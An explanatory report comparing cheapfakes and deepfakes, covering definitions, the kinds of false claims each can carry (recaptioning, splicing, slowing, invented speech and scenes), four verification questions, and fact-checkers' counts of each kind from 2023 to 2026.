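# Cheapfakes and deepfakes: the false claims each can carry and the checks that work on each

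## What cheapfakes and deepfakes are

Cheapfakes and deepfakes are two kinds of misleading photograph, video or sound recording. A cheapfake is genuine material that someone has made misleading without machine learning, by giving it a false caption or editing it with ordinary tools. A deepfake is material that machine learning has generated or altered so that it falsely shows speech, people or events. The word "deepfake", a blend of "deep learning" and "fake", appeared in November 2017, when a Reddit user posted fabricated intimate material with swapped faces, as Liu, Padmanabhan and Viswanathan recount in *What Exactly is a Deepfake?* (2025). Paris and Donovan coined the term "cheap fake" in *Deepfakes and Cheap Fakes* (2019) and argued that successful deception had never needed deepfake technology.

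Cheapfakes and deepfakes can carry the same false claim. For an experiment on Austrian adults, Weikmann, Egelhofer and Lecheler (2025), in *Beyond Credibility*, made three versions of the lie that Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, welcomes only Christian refugees from Ukraine. They started from a real clip of her telling Vatican News in May 2021 that Christian values matter to Europe. In the first version, they left the clip unchanged and put the lie in the caption. In the second, they kept that caption and edited in genuine audio from her interviews with a German broadcaster, in which she says Christian refugees are welcome. For the third, the deepfake, a voice imitator recorded a sentence she never said, and the researchers used an app called Reface to match her lips to it.

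The interview took place nine months before the invasion that drove those refugees out of Ukraine, so checking its date is enough to show that the clip's caption is false. Examining the file can't show this, because nothing in the file has been changed.

### Definitions and the spectrum

Paris and Donovan define a deepfake as a video altered through machine learning to "hybridize or generate human bodies and faces". They define a cheap fake as an audiovisual manipulation made with cheaper, more accessible software, or with none. Their examples are Photoshop, lookalikes, speeding up or slowing down footage, and "re-contextualizing" it, which means relabelling footage of one event as another. Read strictly, their definition of a deepfake excludes a cloned voice on the telephone and a generated picture of an empty flooded street. Generators now make both, so the word needs the wider sense given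 at the start.

Paris and Donovan place the techniques on a spectrum, and *Deepfakes*, a factsheet for policymakers (Davis, Wiggins and Donovan, 2020), lists them from simplest to most demanding. The simplest is re-contextualising, followed by lookalike actors and changes of speed. Face swapping by rotoscoping is next, in which an editor cuts out facial clips and layers them over other footage, and then lip-synching, which maps a voice recording from one setting onto video from another. The more demanding techniques are digital face replacement, synthetic speech that mimics a real voice, and the manipulation of a face's or voice's features. In the most demanding, software generates a face without a source image.

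Paris and Donovan write that as fakes on this spectrum become less technically sophisticated, more of the public can make them. They also remark that staged or relabelled footage is harder for forensic examiners to catch, because there are "no pixels out of order". The easiest fakes to make can therefore be among the hardest to detect from the file, so a verifier can't treat technical difficulty as a measure of danger.

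Weikmann and colleagues distinguish three forms of misleading video by what the manipulator does to the footage. In a decontextualised video, the footage is authentic, but misleading text makes it look like evidence for a false claim. In what they call a cheapfake, conventional editing changes the footage's meaning and strengthens the claim. In a deepfake, machine learning changes the footage so completely that the footage itself contains the false claim.

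Their "cheapfake" is therefore narrower than Paris and Donovan's, and other authors disagree in the same way. Aneja, Riegler and colleagues (2021), in *MMSys'21 Grand Challenge on Detecting Cheapfakes*, apply the word to any manipulation without AI, including a genuine photograph with a false caption, and their competition covered only falsely captioned photographs. The Media Manipulation Casebook's entry *Cheap fake* restricts the word to "altered media" and does not list relabelled footage among its techniques. This affects comparisons of counts, since recaptioned pictures may make up most of one study's cheapfakes and none of another's.

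From here on, "cheapfake" has the wide sense, which covers both recaptioned and edited media. Recaptioned media is unaltered material presented with a false account of what or whom it shows, or of when or where it was recorded. Researchers also call it "decontextualised" or "out of context". Edited media is genuine material that someone has changed by conventional means such as cutting, splicing, slowing or retouching. Fully synthetic media is a type of deepfake that a generator produces from only a prompt or a voice sample, so no original recording exists.

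Definitions of "deepfake" also vary. Liu and colleagues used a language model to sort the definitions in 659 papers, and reviewed by hand the cases where the model's reasoning and answer disagreed. A paper could fall into more than one category. In 95.3% of papers, the definition involved transferring one person's identity onto another, as in a face swap. Only 9.1% covered changing a person's features while keeping their identity, and 5.9% covered wholly invented people. Deceptive purposes were part of the definition in 94.7%. Intent is hard for a verifier to rely on, though, because the same file can be used as a joke or a smear.

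### Cost and the existence of an original

In 2019, deepfakes were still more expensive and harder to make than cheapfakes. The published description of Paris and Donovan's report calls the deepfake process the most reliant on computing and the least accessible to the public. According to the Casebook entry, deepfakes were scarce in the 2020 US presidential election because nobody needed to spend money on AI when basic photoshopping would do.

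That reasoning is out of date. Davis and colleagues wrote in 2020 that free and open-source software already let people without technical skill make deepfakes. By the time of the von der Leyen experiment, people could make them with phone apps. The Swedish Psychological Defence Agency (MPF), on its report page *Visual Disinformation and Visual Literacy* (2026), describes lifelike fabricated images and videos as increasingly easy to create. Veltman writes in *Are you sure that Kimmel clip was real?* (2026) that fake clips of late-night television hosts take less effort to make than other deepfakes.

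Weikmann and colleagues still class deepfakes as the most sophisticated of their three forms, which is true of the software. But the person spreading the lie doesn't have to understand it, and may well do less work than someone splicing three interviews by hand.

It is more useful to sort items by whether an original recording exists and which part of the message is false. Recaptioned media is itself the original, and the words around it are false. Lookalikes belong in this group too, at least when nobody has edited the film, because the camera recorded a real person and only the name is wrong. Edited media has an original that is longer, slower or in a different order, and the false part is the arrangement. A recent example is a spliced speech by Barack Obama, which Full Fact examined in *Viral clip edited to misrepresent Obama's views on democratic ideals* (2026).

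In a deepfake, the falsehood is in the picture or the sound. A deepfake may be an altered version of existing footage. In *FAKE AOC Bare Feet On Desk Video Is AI Faceswap* (2026), the US fact-checking outlet Lead Stories traced a viral video of Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez to older footage of someone else, with her face added by AI. Finding the older clip shows that such a video is fake. Fully synthetic media has no original to find, but an empty search is weak evidence by itself that a clip is synthetic, because a search for a genuine clip that nobody has published before also finds nothing.

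### Where the line blurs

People now use AI tools to edit real photographs for ordinary reasons, and the results don't fit neatly under cheapfakes or deepfakes. In November 2026, US congressman Ro Khanna posted a photograph of a televised football game he was watching with his father. Lead Stories' *AI Watermark in Ro Khanna Football Photo Was Caused by Privacy Blurring* (2026) reports that OpenAI's verification tool found a watermark in the image, a signal that a generator places in its output for a matching reader to find later. Khanna replied that he had used AI to blur some family pictures, and posted a version with those pictures blocked out instead. The tool found no watermark in that version, and a separate AI-media detector, a classifier trained to estimate how likely a file is to be machine-made, rated it unlikely to be AI-generated. The explanation for the blurring comes from Khanna,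 but the second photograph supports it. The first was an AI-altered photograph of a real scene.

In a harder case from the same month, Olivia Reingold, a reporter at *The Free Press*, posted a photograph from the election-night event of Abdul El-Sayed, who won a Michigan Senate seat, as evidence of designer goods among the guests. *Vanity Fair* pointed out that the bag and shoes seemed to lack details found in the real designs. Reingold then explained that ChatGPT had brightened and sharpened the image, but insisted that the woman was real and was wearing those items, as The A.V. Club reported in *Free Press journalist unashamedly admits she "sharpened" anti-El-Sayed photo with ChatGPT*. She may well be right about the items, but ChatGPT appears to have redrawn the bag and shoes, which were the evidence, so the sharpened photograph can't support her claim the way the unprocessed one could.

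Retouching can also be the whole deception, as in the real photograph examined in Lead Stories' *FAKE Image Shows Natalie Harp Smiling With Prominent Teeth And Gums* (2026), which someone had altered with AI to lengthen Harp's teeth and expose her gums. Most of the definitions that Liu and colleagues collected would not cover it, because Harp's identity is unchanged. The functional definition in *Deepfakes and Synthetic Media* (2026) fits better. It reserves the word "deepfake" for media that is plausible enough to create a false impression of "who did what, when, or where" and that AI materially helped to make. The Harp picture arguably meets both conditions, because it shows a smile that never happened. Khanna's blurred photograph does not meet the first condition. Reingold's meets it only if the added details change what a viewer would conclude about the bag and shoes, which is debatable.

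Lip-synching real footage produces a deepfake that is largely genuine. In the von der Leyen version, the face, room and camera work come from the Vatican News interview, and the voice belongs to a real person other than von der Leyen. Only the lip movements are machine-generated, so a test for synthetic speech would be examining a human voice. A deepfake can also combine real video with a cloned voice. Every frame is then authentic, and a test of the pictures alone should find nothing. Both count as deepfakes because machine learning has helped to show speech that did not occur. A verifier who tests only the sound or only the picture may miss the machine-generated part.

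### Four questions for a verifier

These cases become easier to handle once a verifier stops asking whether an item is "fake" and asks four narrower questions:

1. Did a machine make it?
2. Was it altered?
3. Where did it come from?
4. Does it show what is claimed?

Machine generation and alteration are different properties. Splicing alters a recording without any machine learning, while a generator working from a prompt creates a new item without altering an existing one. Any traces of generation or alteration are in the file. Establishing an item's origin means finding out who recorded it, when, and what earlier copies exist. Checking whether it shows what is claimed means comparing the item and the claim with the facts, which requires more than information about the file.

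The answers below cover some of the items above and one new item, a clip that supposedly showed a Madrid encampment being cleared after the 2026 Spanish elections, from Lead Stories' *Video Does NOT Show Madrid Encampment Being Cleaned Up After Spanish Elections* (2026).

| Item | Did a machine make it? | Was it altered? | Where did it come from? | Does it show what is claimed? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
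| Von der Leyen, false caption | No | No | Vatican News interview, May 2021 | No |
| Von der Leyen, cut-in sound | No | Yes | The same interview, with sound from others | No |
| Von der Leyen, new voice and lips | In part | Yes | The same interview, with an imitator's recording | No |
| Khanna's first photograph | In part | Yes | Khanna's account on X | Yes, on Khanna's account |
| Madrid clip | Yes, going by its watermark | No known original | Unknown maker; older than the election | No |

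The first column doesn't reliably predict the last. Even a perfect AI-media detector, used alone, would clear two of the three von der Leyen clips and flag Khanna's living room. The Madrid clip fails two checks because it carries the watermark that OpenAI adds to generated content and predates the election it was supposed to follow. A deepfake can also have a false caption, and here the date would have refuted the caption even if the watermark had been lost.

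The fourth question is also narrower than "is the claim true?". Anti-immigration protests did take place in the English town of Gosport, but Lead Stories found that a video of a crowd chanting "Deport" there was AI-generated (*FAKE Video Of Gosport Anti-Immigration Protest Is AI-Generated*, 2026). Exposing the video removes one piece of evidence, but the protests still happened. Likewise, Aneja and colleagues count a real photograph of the wrong place or event as out of context even when the sentence beside it is true.

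Any test that answers one of these questions will sometimes be wrong. A false positive is an item that a test flags even though the item lacks the property tested for. For an AI-media detector, this is an untouched photograph that the detector scores as machine-made. In Aneja and colleagues' competition, it was a fairly captioned picture that a program labelled out of context.

The base rate is the share of items in a set that have a given property. If 10 pictures in a set of 1,000 are deepfakes, the base rate of deepfakes is 1%. A detector that caught all 10 and wrongly flagged 5% of the other 990 would raise about 50 false alarms, so about five in six of its warnings would be wrong.

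## Which false claims each kind can support

The false claims a fake can support depend on what material the maker starts with and how much of it they can change. Someone with only a genuine clip of a burning building can lie about which city it is in or who started the fire, but can't show the mayor confessing to arson.

### Recaptioning

Recaptioned media shows something that really happened, but viewers rely on the caption for facts the picture doesn't settle, such as the date, the city and people's names. For example, people shared an old video of Dubai airport as footage of the attacks on Riyadh airport, according to the *Culture & Society* page of Full Fact, a British fact-checking charity.

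A caption can also give a false reason for a real event. A viral clip of police officers with a boy was captioned as showing his arrest for fishing. Full Fact's *Viral video does not show boy being arrested for fishing* (2026) cites Cumbria Police, who said officers were responding to a report of a child with a knife, found no knife and arrested nobody. Checking the date and place would not have exposed this caption, because the lie was about why the officers were there. The correction relies on the account of the police force, which knew about the call.

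Recaptioning can't add anything to the picture, so the maker has to find footage that already appears to show what the caption claims. Clear speech also limits what the caption can claim, unless viewers don't know the language or watch with the sound off. In the unaltered von der Leyen clip, she talked only about Christian values, and only the caption mentioned refugees.

People also recaption deepfakes, as with the Madrid clip. In October 2026, people presented an AI-generated video of a mushroom cloud as evidence of Ukrainian military losses, though it had been circulating since 2025, according to Full Fact's *AI mushroom cloud video shared with false claims it shows Ukraine* (2026).

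### Cutting, slowing and splicing

Deleting one word can reverse a statement. In a video from India's 2024 election campaign, opposition politician Rahul Gandhi said that Prime Minister Narendra Modi would not win. Someone removed the "not" with jump cuts, which take a short stretch out of a continuous shot, so Gandhi appeared to predict Modi's victory. Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan describe the case in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *We Looked at 78 Election Deepfakes*.

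An editor can also end a clip early. If a speaker quotes an opponent to disagree with them, a clip that ends after the quotation makes the opponent's view look like the speaker's own. The clip has no join in the middle to notice. But cutting can only remove words, so the maker needs a statement that is already close to the lie. The full recording refutes the cut version, if someone kept it.

Slowing a video changes a speaker's delivery but not the words. Slowed videos made Nancy Pelosi, then Speaker of the US House of Representatives, look drunk in May 2019 and again in August 2020, according to *Cheap fake*. In 2024, someone slowed a speech by Kamala Harris, the Democratic presidential candidate, so that she seemed to slur her words. The maker of such a clip doesn't have to say that the speaker is drunk or ill, because viewers infer it from the slurred voice. Fact-checkers then have no false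 statement to correct.

Slowing a recording leaves the words unchanged, so it supports little beyond false claims about the speaker's condition. It also lowers the pitch of the voice, which a careful editor raises again. The added length is harder to hide, because anyone with the original can measure it. At three-quarters speed, a 60-second passage lasts 80 seconds.

Splicing joins real words from different moments into a statement that the speaker never made. It works best on people with hours of recordings, because the editor needs the right words in a similar tone and with similar background sound. A cutaway to the audience can hide the join in the picture. Even with hours of recordings, the editor may not find every word the false claim needs. The researchers who spliced von der Leyen's interviews could make her say that Christian refugees were welcome, but the word "only", which the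 lie depended on, appeared just in the caption. The deepfake avoided this problem because an imitator recorded its soundtrack.

### Invented speech

A deepfake can make a known person appear to say whatever its maker wants. In March 2022, three weeks into Russia's full-scale invasion, a deepfake video appeared in which Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky, seemed to tell his soldiers to lay down their arms. He had been saying the opposite in public every day, so an editor would have struggled to find real footage to splice into that message. *UK democracy under ‘immense strain’*, reposted by Newswav from *The Independent*, describes a deepfake in which Catherine Connolly seemed to withdraw from Ireland's presidential election three days before the vote in October 2025. She had not withdrawn, and she went on to win the election.

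Viewers of either video infer that a decision has already been made. This makes the lie potent for a few hours or days, but also easy for the person shown to refute. Zelensky answered with his own video the same day, and a candidate who is still campaigning has not withdrawn. A denial is less effective against a claim about a past remark, because someone who had made the remark might deny it too.

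Invented speech can be produced without machine learning. Before the 2024 New Hampshire primary, voters received a robocall in which a clone of President Joe Biden's voice asked them not to vote. Kapoor and Narayanan point out that the call used a fixed recording, which a hired impersonator could have made about as easily. They also doubt that it had much effect, since voters had to believe the president was personally calling to ask them to stay home.

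Some makers attach invented speech to real footage. A video from the 2024 British election campaign opened with the broadcaster David Dimbleby on results night in 2015, then used a fake version of his voice to announce that the Conservatives had won no seats. The genuine opening already showed a real studio and a familiar presenter, so the maker only had to fake the voice. Press Gazette reports that fact-checkers at the news agency PA thought the video clearly fake and probably satire, though there was some concern that it could confuse people if shared on polling day.

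The words in a deepfake may be close to ones that the person published. In November 2026, a clip circulated of the philosopher Hannah Arendt lecturing on totalitarianism. Full Fact's *AI video of philosopher Hannah Arendt shared online* (2026) identifies it as an AI rendition that paraphrases her published work. A viewer might get a fair idea of her views but wrongly believe that she gave this lecture, and anyone quoting from it would be quoting a paraphrase.

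### Private recordings

Supposed private recordings are harder to refute than public statements. In one audio clip, first shared in 2023, Keir Starmer appears to say, with an expletive, that he hates Liverpool. Full Fact concluded that there was no evidence the recording was real and that AI may have generated it. That verdict is weaker than "fake", but the evidence probably doesn't support a stronger one.

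A fake is harder to expose when it is presented as a secret audio recording. Listeners expect such a recording to sound poor, so they may excuse faults that would seem suspicious in a broadcast. There is no face to examine, and nobody expects a second recording or an official transcript. A cheapfake maker would need an impersonator, or a tape on which the target had already said something close enough to edit. Neither a cheapfake maker nor a deepfake maker can easily give a credible account of who recorded the remark, where, and how it got out.

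### Invented scenes

Many generated scenes show no famous people. In one video from late 2026, a woman argues that churches should stop ringing their bells on Sunday mornings because it disturbs Muslims. Full Fact's *Fake video of woman complaining about church bells was made with AI* (2026) shows that she was generated with AI. In another, England flags hang from a block of flats after a resident has supposedly been made to take his down. Full Fact's *Video of England flags hanging from flats* (2026) cites badly drawn St George's crosses and glitches in the sound as signs of AI generation.

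Nobody in these scenes can come forward to deny them, and a quarrel between neighbours might well leave no public record. The scenes encourage viewers to draw a general conclusion, perhaps that Muslims or their supporters want to silence churches. Even a genuine clip of one anonymous woman would be poor evidence for that, because it could make a grievance vivid without showing how common it is.

Other makers put a known person into an event. Lead Stories' *Video Of Russell Brand Being Assaulted In Jail Is Fake* (2026) covers a video that appears to show the comedian being beaten by another inmate in a British prison. Someone had used AI to put his head on the victim's body in a real clip of a cell fight, posted in July 2026. The poster also credited the video to the celebrity news site TMZ, which had not published it.

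False claims can also be flattering. Full Fact found a spate of Facebook posts that paired AI pictures of British politicians with heartwarming stories. It examined one about Nigel Farage's compassion for animals, which seemed to be complete fiction. A picture like this can't show that the politician did the good deed at an identifiable time or place, so the claim depends mostly on the caption.

### Invented policies

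The makers of these videos invent an alarming policy and present it as an official announcement or a television news item. Full Fact's *Revealed* counted 10 such videos checked since late July 2025, which had been shared more than 300,000 times in total. The supposed policies restricted personal freedoms, for example by monitoring cash withdrawals or fining people for sitting too long on a public bench. TikTok banned 14 accounts after that investigation. Full Fact checked at least 45 new claims in the same format between late September and 22 December, including a £500 "Christmas decoration tax" (*New wave of fake stories about curbs on personal freedoms*, 2025).

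Those are counts of claims, not of deepfakes. Full Fact's *Five lessons from our fact checking in 2025* (2025) describes AI as "often used" in them, so an editor may have made some with an ordinary voiceover.

One video that did imitate a real person, dated 12 October 2025, appeared to show Starmer announcing a nationwide curfew from 11 pm, with fines or arrest for anyone who broke it. NewsGuard, a company that tracks online misinformation, traced it to a network of 73 TikTok accounts and found that 38 others in the network had posted similar curfew videos. The video had 430,000 views, and one copy on X had 760,000.

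The claim was easy to check, because a government can't impose a curfew without telling people. NewsGuard searched government press releases and reliable news sources and found no such policy. Full Fact searched Hansard, the record of what is said in Parliament, and found no announcement. It also noted that France, Spain and the Netherlands had introduced curfews during the pandemic, though the UK government never imposed one nationwide. That history may have made the invented curfew seem more plausible than a tax on Christmas decorations.

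### Generated footage of real events

The AI-generated Gosport video accompanied a claim that was mostly true. A Facebook account called UK Today posted it on 8 November 2026, two weeks after the real march, under a headline about hundreds of people gathering. Lead Stories found more clapping on the soundtrack than the visible hands could account for, a shop with one sign reading "Tesco" and another reading "Teso", and a phone that vanished from a protester's hand. The account disclosed its use of AI at the end of the caption, where anyone who stopped at the headline would miss it.

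The video falsifies the details of the protest. It gives viewers an impression of the crowd's size, behavior and chants, but it isn't evidence for any of these, so it can't show whether the real marchers chanted "Deport".

This kind of deepfake can mislead someone who searches carelessly for corroboration. Someone who looks up the Gosport protest will find genuine news reports and may conclude that the footage is genuine too. AI tools can make a similar mistake. In November 2025, both Grok, a chatbot on X, and Google Lens's AI summaries wrongly identified fake imagery as showing the Huntingdon train attack. But real events also tend to be filmed, which can give fact-checkers genuine footage to compare with a fake. Full Fact's *Video of opposing groups protesting outside Basingstoke hotel is AI* (2026) compared the video with genuine footage of the protests and found that they did not match.

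AI enhancement can also add false detail to a face. On 27 September 2026, a sharp picture circulated of suspects arrested near RAF Fairford, an air base in England. Lead Stories' *AI Enhanced Picture of Fairford Suspects NOT An Original Photograph* (2026) concluded that someone had probably used AI to enhance a blurry photograph of the arrest. The arrest was real, but the added detail is no better as evidence than the detail added to Reingold's sharpened photograph, and it could lead people to identify the wrong person.

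### What the maker needs and what a checker can find

A cheapfake maker needs existing recordings, such as footage of a suitable airport or a clip of Gandhi saying a sentence with "not" in it. A checker who finds the original recording can compare it with the cheapfake. A deepfake maker can generate a recording to fit the claim, but can't generate everything else that would exist if the claim were true. A real curfew, for example, would have produced official documents, questions in Parliament and police instructions.

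How much that absence counts depends on the claim. Suppose, for illustration, that a real national curfew would leave a findable record 99 times out of 100, and that an invented one never would. Finding nothing then cuts the odds that the curfew is real to a hundredth of what they were. If a real private insult would leave such a record only 5 times out of 100, finding nothing cuts the odds that it is real by 5%. This is why the Liverpool recording was harder to dismiss than the curfew video.

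The Brand video is an exception because it is a deepfake with an original to find. Another exception is a 2024 video with stage actors that spread the false claim that Harris had been involved in a hit-and-run. A staged cheapfake like that has no earlier, innocent version, so a checker has to look for records of the accident, as with a generated scene.

Kapoor and Narayanan argue that AI has not fundamentally changed political misinformation. They reviewed 78 uses of AI in the 2024 elections, from a database kept by the magazine *WIRED*, and judged 39 to be deceptive. They estimated that someone could have made similar content in each of those 39 cases without AI for no more than a few hundred dollars, for example by hiring a video editor or a voice actor. One supposed AI video in the database actually featured a hired actor.

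The estimate is persuasive for a single video planned in advance. It is less persuasive for the curfew network, where 39 accounts posted versions of one story, although variations on a script would have cost less than the first video. A few hundred dollars is also a barrier to a person who wants to make a joke or annoy a neighbour, and generators have largely removed that barrier.

### How many AI fakes could do harm

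By October 2026, AI-generated falsehoods made up nearly a quarter of Full Fact's checks. That month, Joseph O'Leary asked in Full Fact's *What's the harm?* (2026) how many of them cause harm. Full Fact's *AI-Generated Misinformation in the UK*, a study with the University of Westminster, addressed that question by examining 112 items that circulated between 1 January 2025 and 31 March 2026. The set included videos, fabricated audio, manipulated images and false statements from chatbots, and people across the UK had seen the items tens of millions of times. The researchers call the study a snapshot, so its percentages describe only these 112 items, not AI misinformation in general.

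They applied a model by Peter Cunliffe-Jones, the founder of the fact-checking organisation Africa Check, who developed it from a review of the literature and 250 examples of false information in Africa. As CAMRI's *Trial finds predictive model helps fact-checkers identify false claims* explains, users work through three questions:

1. Would someone who believed the claim have a substantively false understanding of the facts?
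2. Do enough people believe it to bring about the consequence in question?
3. Do those people have the means and the motivation to act on it?

The number of people who must believe a false claim for it to cause harm depends on the harm. One believer is enough for a vigilante attack or for someone to take a useless medicine, while changing an election result may require thousands.

The researchers judged that 94 of the 112 items (83.9%) created a substantively false or misleading understanding. The other 18 were only narrowly inaccurate. The Arendt lecture appeared too late for the study, but it looks like it could belong in the second group.

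Only 46 items (41.1%) had a substantive potential to cause or contribute to specific consequences, such as unrest, financial loss through scams or damage to health. The remaining 66 had little or no such potential. Under the model, a narrowly inaccurate item has no misinformation effect, so all 46 should be among the 94 that misled people substantively. The other 48 of those 94 seemed unlikely to lead to such consequences.

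The researchers also recorded who might be affected by each of the 58 potential outcomes they list. Thirty-nine could affect a large part or the whole of society, for example by changing political attitudes. A single video's contribution is hardest to establish for these outcomes. Ten could affect a particular group, such as Jews, Muslims or trans people, eight could affect individuals in no particular group, and one could affect a specific person.

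These are all judgements about potential, and they depend on who makes them. In a 2024 trial of the model on 100 claims, outside evaluators warned that applying it "accurately and consistently across individuals or organizations poses a challenge". The 112 items also included no comparison group of cheapfakes, so the study can't establish whether a false curfew claim is more dangerous as a deepfake of Starmer than as an old clip of him with a new caption.

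### Claims and techniques compared

The cases in brackets are the ones described above. "Hard" means that the technique works only with unusually convenient material.

| False claim | Recaptioning | Cutting or splicing | Slowing | Deepfake |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| This happened at another time or place | Yes (Dubai airport as Riyadh) | Can remove clues to the real place | No | Yes (mushroom cloud) |
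| This happened for another reason | Yes (boy and police) | Yes, by removing what came before | No | Yes, with an invented scene |
| This person said the opposite | Hard, unless viewers can't follow the words | Yes (Gandhi) | No | Yes |
| This person announced a decision | Hard, without an old announcement or an impersonator | Hard, without the right words on tape | No | Yes (Zelensky, Connolly) |
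| This person is drunk or unwell | Hard, without a real stumble | Yes, by keeping only the stumbles | Yes (Pelosi, Harris) | Yes |
| This person was caught saying something in private | Hard, without an impersonator | Hard, without a private tape | No | Yes (possibly Starmer on Liverpool) |
| This person was in an incident | Yes, with a lookalike or actors (Harris hit-and-run) | Hard | No | Yes (Brand) |
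| The government is bringing in a new restriction | Yes, with an old or foreign announcement | Hard, without the right words on tape | No | Yes (curfew) |
| A real event looked like this | Yes, with footage of another event | Yes, by selecting untypical moments | Can change how people seem to move | Yes (Gosport, Basingstoke) |

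## How often fact-checkers find each kind

Nobody has a complete list of misleading posts, so researchers estimate how often people use cheapfakes and deepfakes by counting the articles that fact-checkers publish about each. These counts show many more cheapfakes than deepfakes in 2023 and 2024. Cheapfakes probably still outnumber deepfakes in 2026, but by less, and the evidence is weaker.

### How to read a count

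The percentage of fact-checks that deal with each kind depends on which fact-checks are in the sample, how they are sorted and which total the percentage is based on. The choice of total causes the most confusion. Suppose fact-checkers publish 100 articles in a month. Forty deal with false statements that need no picture, 35 with recaptioned media, 10 with edited media and 15 with deepfakes. Deepfakes then make up 15% of all articles, 25% of those about misleading media and 60% of those about files that someone altered or generated. Each figure is correct, and published counts use all three totals.

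Several counts rely on ClaimReview, a set of tags that fact-checkers add to a web page so that search engines can recognise it as a fact-check. These counts miss the work of fact-checkers who don't use the tags. *AMMEBA* (Dufour, Pathak and colleagues, 2024) cites a 2023 survey in which 60% of fact-checkers used them.

### The record to late 2023

Dufour and colleagues, most of them at Google, collected about 135,800 English-language fact-checks from 166 websites. Two American sites, Snopes and PolitiFact, supplied more than a fifth of them. The dataset, AMMeBa ("Annotated Misinformation, Media-Based"), ends on 18 November 2023.

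Human raters first decided whether a picture, video or recording mattered to each claim. They counted it as mattering if removing it would make the claim incoherent or much less effective, take away its evidence, or leave no claim at all. The researchers admit that this is partly subjective, and the raters needed several trial rounds to agree. About 80% of the most recent claims included media that mattered in this way.

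The raters then sorted the images by how people had used them to mislead. The most common type was "context manipulation", Dufour and colleagues' term for an image presented with a false claim about what it depicts. These images were "frequently unmodified", so the category is slightly wider than recaptioned media. Simple methods, especially context manipulation, still accounted for a majority of the images at the end of the period studied.

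AI-generated images were rare in fact-checks until spring 2023, years after heavy press coverage of the threat began, and then increased sharply. AMMeBa captures only the first months of that rise, so we can't assume from it that simple methods are still the majority in 2026. Videos overtook images in 2022 and featured in more than 60% of media-based claims, but most of AMMeBa's detailed coding is of images and would not include slowed speeches or spliced interviews.

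### The 2024 elections

The News Literacy Project documented misinformation about the 2024 US election and found that people had used cheapfakes seven times as often as AI-generated content, as Kapoor and Narayanan report for the Knight First Amendment Institute. Kapoor and Narayanan also cite an Indian fact-checker who reviewed roughly ten times as many cheapfakes and conventionally edited items as deepfakes. In Bangladesh, cheapfakes were more than 20 times as common as deepfakes.

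These ratios compare cheapfakes with deepfakes, so text-only claims don't affect them. But the ratios depend on whether each organisation counted recaptioned pictures as cheapfakes.

Kapoor and Narayanan's review of 78 election items can't be used to calculate the ratio of cheapfakes to deepfakes, because the items came from a *WIRED* database that lists only uses of AI. Half of those uses were not deceptive, so counting every AI-made item as a deepfake would overstate the number of deepfakes. Of 22 uses in campaigning, 19 seemed meant to improve a campaign's materials, and one Californian candidate who had lost his voice to laryngitis openly used a clone of it to speak to voters.

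Kapoor and Narayanan acknowledge that the database may also be incomplete. The German Marshall Fund, a US think tank, listed 133 election deepfakes. It began collecting in September 2023, which may explain part of the difference.

### The Philippine midterms of 2025

In the Philippines, the fact-checking coalition Tsek.ph identified 35 different altered claims between 11 February and 10 May 2025, during the midterm election campaign. *AI fakery rises, but cheapfakes still rule the race* (Gonzales and Chua, 2025) classes 11 of them as likely deepfakes and 24 as "shallowfakes", its word for simpler manipulations. One deepfake inserted the First Lady, Liza Araneta-Marcos, dancing, into a campaign video for her family's political rivals. One set of shallowfakes reused a television host's real endorsement of one Senate candidate to make the host appear to back 12 others.

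Deepfakes made up 31% of Tsek.ph's 35 items, compared with about 12% implied by the News Literacy Project's ratio. Much of the difference may come from which items were counted, rather than from rapid growth in deepfakes. Tsek.ph's items were all *altered* claims, which would not normally include an untouched photograph with a false caption. If the coalition had also found 35 recaptioned items, for example, the deepfake share would have been 16%. The count is also small, so reclassifying three or four doubtful cases would change the share by about ten percentage points.

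### The European series

The longest recent series comes from the European Digital Media Observatory (EDMO), an EU-funded body with a network of fact-checking organisations. EDMO sends them a monthly questionnaire and totals the articles they published and the number that concerned content created or manipulated with AI. The AI share is a percentage of all fact-checks, including those about statistics, quotations and rumours.

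EDMO's *AI-generated disinformation hits a new record in October as information integrity crumbles* (2025) put the share of AI-generated disinformation at 12%. Three months later, it reached a new record of 20%, according to EDMO's *Crises in the USA, Venezuela, Greenland and Iran fuel disinformation in Europe* (2026). The table shows the share for selected months.

| Month | Fact-checks | Involving AI content | Share |
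|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | 1,722 | 210 | 12% |
| November 2025 | 1,486 | 205 | 14% |
| December 2025 | 1,605 | 252 | 16% |
| January 2026 | 1,633 | 325 | 20% |
| February 2026 | 1,253 | 211 | 17% |
| March 2026 | 1,690 | 338 | 20% |
| June 2026 | 1,361 | 210 | 15% |
| July 2026 | 1,397 | 253 | 18% |
| September 2026 | 1,525 | 235 | 15% |

The share stopped rising after March. It was about 11% in May, lower than in the previous October, and rose four points in June, according to EDMO's *FIFA World Cup 2026* (2026). It dipped again in August. The EU average for October 2026 was 18%, according to *Le proteste in Francia e in Italia alimentano la disinformazione xenofoba* (2026) from IDMO, EDMO's Italian partner. That is 1.5 times the share a year earlier, but slightly below the peak.

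The peaks coincided with dramatic news. In March, 39% of the network's fact-checks were about the US–Israeli war on Iran, and EDMO's *Disinformation about the US–Israel war on Iran* (2026) describes people on both sides sharing AI-generated scenes of combat. EDMO linked June's increase to a fashion for AI-generated videos of World Cup fans, many of them sexualised. A month's share therefore depends partly on whether people want to see events that few cameras recorded, or whether videos of the events can make money. The Spanish fact-checker Maldita, for example, found a network of TikTok accounts earning money from AI videos of protests in Iran and Venezuela.

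A country's share of fact-checks about AI-generated content can be far from the European average. In October 2026, three Italian fact-checking projects published 133 articles, and 42 of them (31.6%) were about AI-generated content. Many of the fakes showed protests in France and Italy, including one of Paris in flames. IDMO notes that Italy's share had been above the European average for several months.

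EDMO counts fact-checking articles, and several organisations often check the same story, so one false story can add many articles to the total. In October 2025, for example, fact-checkers in eight countries examined a false report that Hamburg had banned school music lessons because Islam forbids music. An AI video checked that widely will affect the AI share more than several local cheapfakes will. The number of contributing organisations also changes. EDMO's *AI-generated disinformation is on the rise* (2026) drew on 38 organisations for December 2025, up from 32 in October. These effects are unlikely to explain the whole rise from 12% to 20%, but they are a reason not to read much into a change of two percentage points.

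### Full Fact and Agência Lupa

In Britain, Full Fact suspected AI in four of the fact-checks it published in November 2024 and in at least 27 in October 2025, though it did not attempt a rigorous count. Part of the increase came from the invented restrictions on personal freedoms. These figures are numbers of articles, so they can't be combined into a single trend with the share of nearly a quarter that Full Fact gave a year later. That share is higher than EDMO's average for the same month, which is also a share of all fact-checks.

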